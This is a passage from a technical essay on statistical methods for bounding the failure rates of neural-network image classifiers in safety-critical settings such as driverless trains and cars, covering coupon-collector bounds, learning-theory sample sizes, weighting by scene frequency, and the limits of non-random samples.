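The Good–Turing estimate depends heavily on how finely the images are divided into classes. Ma and colleagues found 4,999 patterns of most active neurons in 5,000 photographs. All but one pattern occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next photograph has a new pattern is 99.96 percent. If every class in a sample appears at least twice, the estimate is zero, but the sample may still have missed some classes. For example, a class that makes up one image in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000 images.

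### Obstacles on a railway line

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies sampling to a system for slow freight trains that run without staff on board. The danger is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. The paper sets the tolerable rate of this error at 10^−7 per hour, or once in ten million hours.

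Their method builds on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every coupon in a series when each packet contains a random one. For ℓ classes with probabilities p₁ to p_ℓ, the average number of random images needed to see them all is

∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × … × (1 − e^(−p_ℓ x))] dx

If the ℓ classes are equally likely, the average number of images needed to see them all is ℓ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/ℓ). For the 72 cells in the simulated road example, if equally likely, the average is about 350 images, and a 95 percent chance of seeing all 72 takes about 520. Rare classes raise the average quickly. If one cell has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the average is at least 10,000 images.

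For the train, the classes come from the network itself. Imagine all the images that the network labels "obstacle" as land and all the others as water. The land may form several islands, and two images belong to the same class if they lie on the same island, meaning that one can change gradually into the other without losing the label on the way. To calculate the islands, Gleirscher and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU and follow the directions in which an image can change without affecting the output. The test then has four steps:

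1. Draw random images from a large database of obstacles on tracks until every island contains at least one. If many images fall on no island, retrain the network and start again.
2. Repeat this many times to estimate the probability of each island and the number of images that nearly always suffices.
3. Suppose that there is also a hidden class of obstacles that the network mistakes for a clear track, with probability p_u. Scale the other probabilities down to make room for it, and calculate how many images would be needed to see every class, including the hidden one.
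4. Draw that many. If no such obstacle appears, conclude with the chosen confidence that the list of islands is complete.

Suppose each randomly drawn test image belongs to one of three classes, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Seeing all three takes fewer than seven images on average. If there is also a hidden class with a probability of 0.1 percent, the average rises to about 1,000 images, and a 95 percent chance of seeing every class takes about 3,000.

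These numbers match those from the zero-failure bound because every image in the database shows an obstacle. An image that falls on no island is therefore an error, which the tester would notice without knowing about islands. Gleirscher and colleagues propose their method because plain counting takes too many images, citing an estimate of 10^13 for an error probability of 10^−12. But their formula gives an average of at least 1/p_u images, or 10^12 for a hidden class with probability 10^−12. The islands may show whether a sample is varied, but they do not seem to greatly reduce the number of images needed to rule out rare errors.

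In a later report, Peleska's group tried both approaches on MNIST. Wiesbrock and Großmann write that the group started with a plain pass-or-fail model and then used the network's own classes to get stronger estimates of the required sample size. They doubt that the second approach would work for complicated scenes, where the islands may be unmanageable and labelled images scarce. They also object that the group assumes the training and validation data are complete and representative, so the method cannot detect gaps in them.

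The railway design can meet the limit on dangerous failures without a nearly perfect network. Each detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and it reports an obstacle if either channel does. If each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles independently, both miss 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16 percent. The probability that three independent modules all fail is 0.0016³. At two encounters a day, this gives 3.4 × 10^−10 dangerous failures an hour, far below the limit.

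This calculation assumes that the six channels fail independently. If one obstacle in 1,000 caused all six to fail, perhaps a grey tarpaulin on grey ballast, the failure rate would be 8.3 × 10^−5 per hour, more than 800 times the limit. To meet the limit, the channels must fail together in fewer than about 1.2 in a million encounters, and showing this by random sampling takes some 2.5 million obstacle images without a joint failure. Gleirscher and colleagues instead propose a statistical test of whether the channels base their decisions on unrelated pixels. This takes less effort but gives only indirect evidence about whether the channels fail together.

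### A sample size fixed before testing

The coupon-collector formula requires the probability of every class and assumes that each image belongs to only one. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) avoid both requirements in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*. They ask how many random tests of an ordinary program it takes before further tests stop reaching new code.

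Their answer comes from a theory about how many examples a learning program needs. Imagine a learner that watches the tests and tries to work out, for each of n code elements, whether it runs always, never or sometimes. There are 3^n possible answers. An answer that conflicts with more than a fraction ε of all possible runs survives m random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. If the total for all 3^n answers is to stay below δ, it is enough that

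m ≥ (n × ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Nobody has to run the learner, and the tester can work out m before the first test. For a small program that sorts triangles by type, with 16 blocks of code and both ε and δ at 0.1, the formula gives 199 tests. (The paper prints the number of answers as n³ in places, but its results use 3^n.)

The formula also works for cells, although the paper does not use it that way. With 72 cells and both ε and δ at 0.05, it calls for 1,642 random images. After testing them, the tester can be 95 percent confident that at most 5 percent of future images will fall into an unseen cell, however unevenly images are spread across the cells. A million cells would require about 22 million images.

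Walkinshaw and colleagues tested the bound on 2,400 recorded drives of a driving program in the CARLA simulator, with ε at 0.2 and δ at 0.1. For each of 32 source files, randomly selecting the calculated number of drives gave practically the same code coverage as using all 2,400. They also generated random tests for 7,198 Java classes and excluded the 4.7 percent where the tests crashed or took too long. Doubling the number of tests raised coverage by more than ten percentage points in only 0.3 percent of the remaining classes.

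Strictly, ε limits the share of future runs that would do something new, but Walkinshaw and colleagues read it as a limit on the share of code still to be reached. That second share can be much larger if half the program runs only on a rare input, which they suspect explains the exceptions. The bigger problem for an image classifier is that one image already runs nearly all the code. A tester could count neurons instead. For the 138 neurons of LeNet-4, about 15,500 random images would ensure, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 1 percent of future images turn on a neuron that was never on before. But neuron coverage is a poor guide to errors, even with a precise bound.

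### Weighting the tests by how common the scenes are

Testers often cannot draw images at random from real traffic, so Wiesbrock and Großmann propose drawing them from a model of the traffic. They start with a list of conditions and attach a probability to each cell. They call the result a probabilistically extended ontology, where an ontology is a formal list of the things that can occur and how they relate.

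Wiesbrock's 2026 report explains the purpose with a classifier that gets 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs right. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 percent accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 percent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is

(4/7) × 95 + (3/7) × 85 = 90.7 percent

Both testers could have found this figure by weighting their results, but a lopsided sample makes the weighted estimate less precise. The first tester's result relies on only 100 dogs, so its margin of error is about ±3.1 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, compared with ±1.8 for 1,000 animals in the right proportions. Wiesbrock notes that significance levels have to be recalculated after weighting. A cell without tests cannot be weighted, so an estimate for the whole domain needs at least one test in every cell common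 enough to affect the result.

Nobody can write down a probability for each of 2^50 cells, so in Wiesbrock's method experts specify only the distribution of each condition and the main dependencies, such as how height varies with age or that fewer pedestrians are out on rainy days. Algorithms then fill in the rest. The approach is laborious, and a wrong guess about a dependency affects many cells, but the assumptions are explicit, so a customer or an auditor can dispute them.

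With such a model, a tester can also decide where to spend a limited number of tests. The standard rule, Neyman allocation, gives each cell a number of tests proportional to

(the cell's share of scenes) × √(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is a rough guess at the cell's failure rate. (Wiesbrock and Großmann print it without the square root.) Suppose dry roads make up 90 percent of scenes with a failure rate of 1 percent, and icy roads make up 10 percent with a failure rate of 50 percent. Icy roads should then get 36 percent of the tests.

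An average failure rate can still hide a much higher rate for one group. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that is allowed to miss a person on the tracks in at most one case in 100 million. It misses people with light skin once in ten billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If the groups are equally large, the average is almost exactly at the limit. He argues that the system has to meet the limit for each group separately, which requires a full-size sample from each group.

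### Separate estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep such an estimate for every situation and update it while the system is in use. They have in mind a classifier that runs in "shadow mode", where it processes real camera images but does not control the car. If it has found r people in a certain situation and missed s, then by default

estimated detection rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

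uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no data, the rate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. If the system is 80 percent sure that it is raining, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a failure in the rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

Herd and colleagues tried this with YOLOv12, a network that finds objects in pictures, on 10,000 images from a large collection of American driving scenes. Across all situations, it found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, a detection rate of 65 percent with almost no uncertainty. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 and missed 17, for an estimated rate of 25 percent with an uncertainty of 0.083. The overall rate does not show the poor result in these conditions or the lack of data about them.

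They treat the foggy scenes mainly as a case for collecting more data, but the evidence seems stronger than that. In their own model, detecting 5 out of 22 people makes a detection rate between about 10 and 44 percent likely, all well below 65 percent. But they count people, not pictures. Several of the 22 may be in the same photograph, in which case they provide less evidence than 22 people photographed separately.

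Sorting errors can badly distort estimates for rare situations. Herd and colleagues moved some clear-day results into other situations, and even small amounts visibly affected the foggy one. By their formula, moving 1 percent of the clear-day results would raise the foggy estimate from 25 to 51 percent and cut its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. They conclude that sorting errors mostly blur the differences between situations and do not create false confidence, which looks too optimistic for situations with little data.

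CUBICS does not solve the problem of having too many cells either. With dozens of conditions, most situations would have no data, and their estimates would stay near the default of 0.5. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping situations in a hierarchy but have not yet done so.

### Four assumptions

All these methods need independent images. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records 3,000 in five minutes, probably on one road in one kind of weather. If the classifier labels them all correctly, that is good evidence about those five minutes, but the 3/n bound does not apply to driving in general. A tester would have to pick moments at random from many drives, and even then images from the same car or the same winter are related. Choosing the next test based on earlier results also breaks independence, so Walkinshaw and colleagues rule out tools that steer towards code that earlier tests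 have not run.

The sample also has to match real scenes. In the earlier example, a network failed on 40 percent of snowy images and 1 percent of others, so its true error rate was 1.8 percent. If the tester's model made only 0.2 percent of images snowy instead of 2 percent, the estimate would be 1.1 percent. A sample taken entirely in summer would give no information about errors on snowy images, however large the sample.

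After deployment, both the network and the road can change. The old bound does not apply to a retrained network. New kinds of vehicle or new sales regions change the mix of images. If 1 percent of images now show something absent from the sample, a bound of 0.1 percent rises to 1.1 percent, because the network might fail on all of those images. CUBICS gives old and new results equal weight, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that its estimates may be overconfident if performance drifts.

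Finally, the labels have to be right. Random labelling mistakes make a good network look worse. Mistakes that the labeller and the network share are more dangerous, because the test then counts as passed. This happens, for instance, when both miss a pedestrian in the fog. If labellers overlook half of the network's errors in this way, and 3,000 images produce no visible error, we can conclude only that the true error rate is below 0.2 percent.

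### "You will never have enough images"

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that the sampling assumption almost always fails in computer vision. Developers typically choose categories and fill them with pictures from search engines or their own cameras. Pollsters call this quota sampling, and it is not random, because a picture that nobody uploaded cannot be selected.

They use a formula for the average squared error of an accuracy estimate from n out of N possible images:

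average of ρ² × ((N − 1) / n) × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the network's results over all images, and ρ is the correlation between whether an image is in the sample and whether the network classifies it correctly. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero. Goldman and Tsotsos suppose that ρ² is 0.01 and that the sample contains half of all possible images. The estimate is then no better than one from 100 random images. If there are 10^20 possible images, half of them is 5 × 10^19, more than any data set will ever contain. Goldman and Tsotsos also cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of ten.

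The example with half of all images does not prove that a test needs that many, because the largest possible ρ depends on the sample size. Goldman and Tsotsos also give a limit on ρ², which is about n/N for small samples. A million images out of 10^20 therefore cannot have a ρ above about 10^−7, and a ρ of 0.1 is possible only if the sample contains at least about 1 percent of all images.

If a network correctly classifies 95 percent of the pictures people upload but only 90 percent of the images a car's camera records, a test on uploaded pictures will overestimate its accuracy on the car's images by about five percentage points, whether the test uses a thousand pictures or a billion. The size of this gap cannot be estimated from the uploaded pictures alone.

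Goldman and Tsotsos themselves suggest one way to get a random sample. A hospital can collect every X-ray it takes in a year, and these images serve as a random sample if the next year is similar. A car maker could likewise have its fleet save pictures at random moments. 3,000 random pictures then give the same bound whether there are 10^20 or 10^400 possible images. The result holds only for that hospital or for the roads the fleet uses, and applying it anywhere else requires a further assumption. Herd and colleagues' shadow mode is one source of such data.

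The weighting Wiesbrock proposes is a partial remedy. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that weighting in general needs reliable outside data, such as a census, and that no census of images exists. Weather records and traffic counts can supply some of this data, because the tester needs to know only how common fog is, not how common each foggy picture is. But weighting cannot correct a bias within a cell. If photographers take foggy pictures only when the fog is thin, the foggy cell will look easier than it is.

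Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that evaluation should look at how a network reaches its decisions rather than at its accuracy. That could expose a network that recognises ships by the water around them, but it would not produce a failure rate. They restrict their argument to uses where someone has to prove that failures stay below a threshold, and that proof requires a failure rate.

### Rare scenes and widespread errors

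Random sampling and coverage testing tend to find different faults. Suppose a network fails on every image in one cell, and one real image in 100,000 belongs to that cell. A random sample of 10,000 images has a 9.5 percent chance of including one. A tester working through a list of cells that includes this one finds the fault with a single image. The fault matters because a car processing ten images a second would encounter an image from that cell about every three hours.

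Now suppose the network fails on 0.5 percent of images in each of a domain's 72 cells. A tester who runs one test per cell has a 30 percent chance of finding any error, and one who finds none might report complete coverage and a perfect result. A random sample of 3,000 images would contain about 15 errors and give a usable estimate of the rate.

One test in every cell is also weak evidence about failure rates under a cautious planning rule that Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest. They assume that a cell with t tests has a failure rate of at least 1/(t + 1), even if all the tests passed. With one test per cell, the assumed failure rate in each of the 72 cells would be at least one half. Lowering it to 0.1 percent in every cell would take 999 tests per cell, or about 72,000 in all, compared with 3,000 random images to bound the average failure rate at 0.1 percent.
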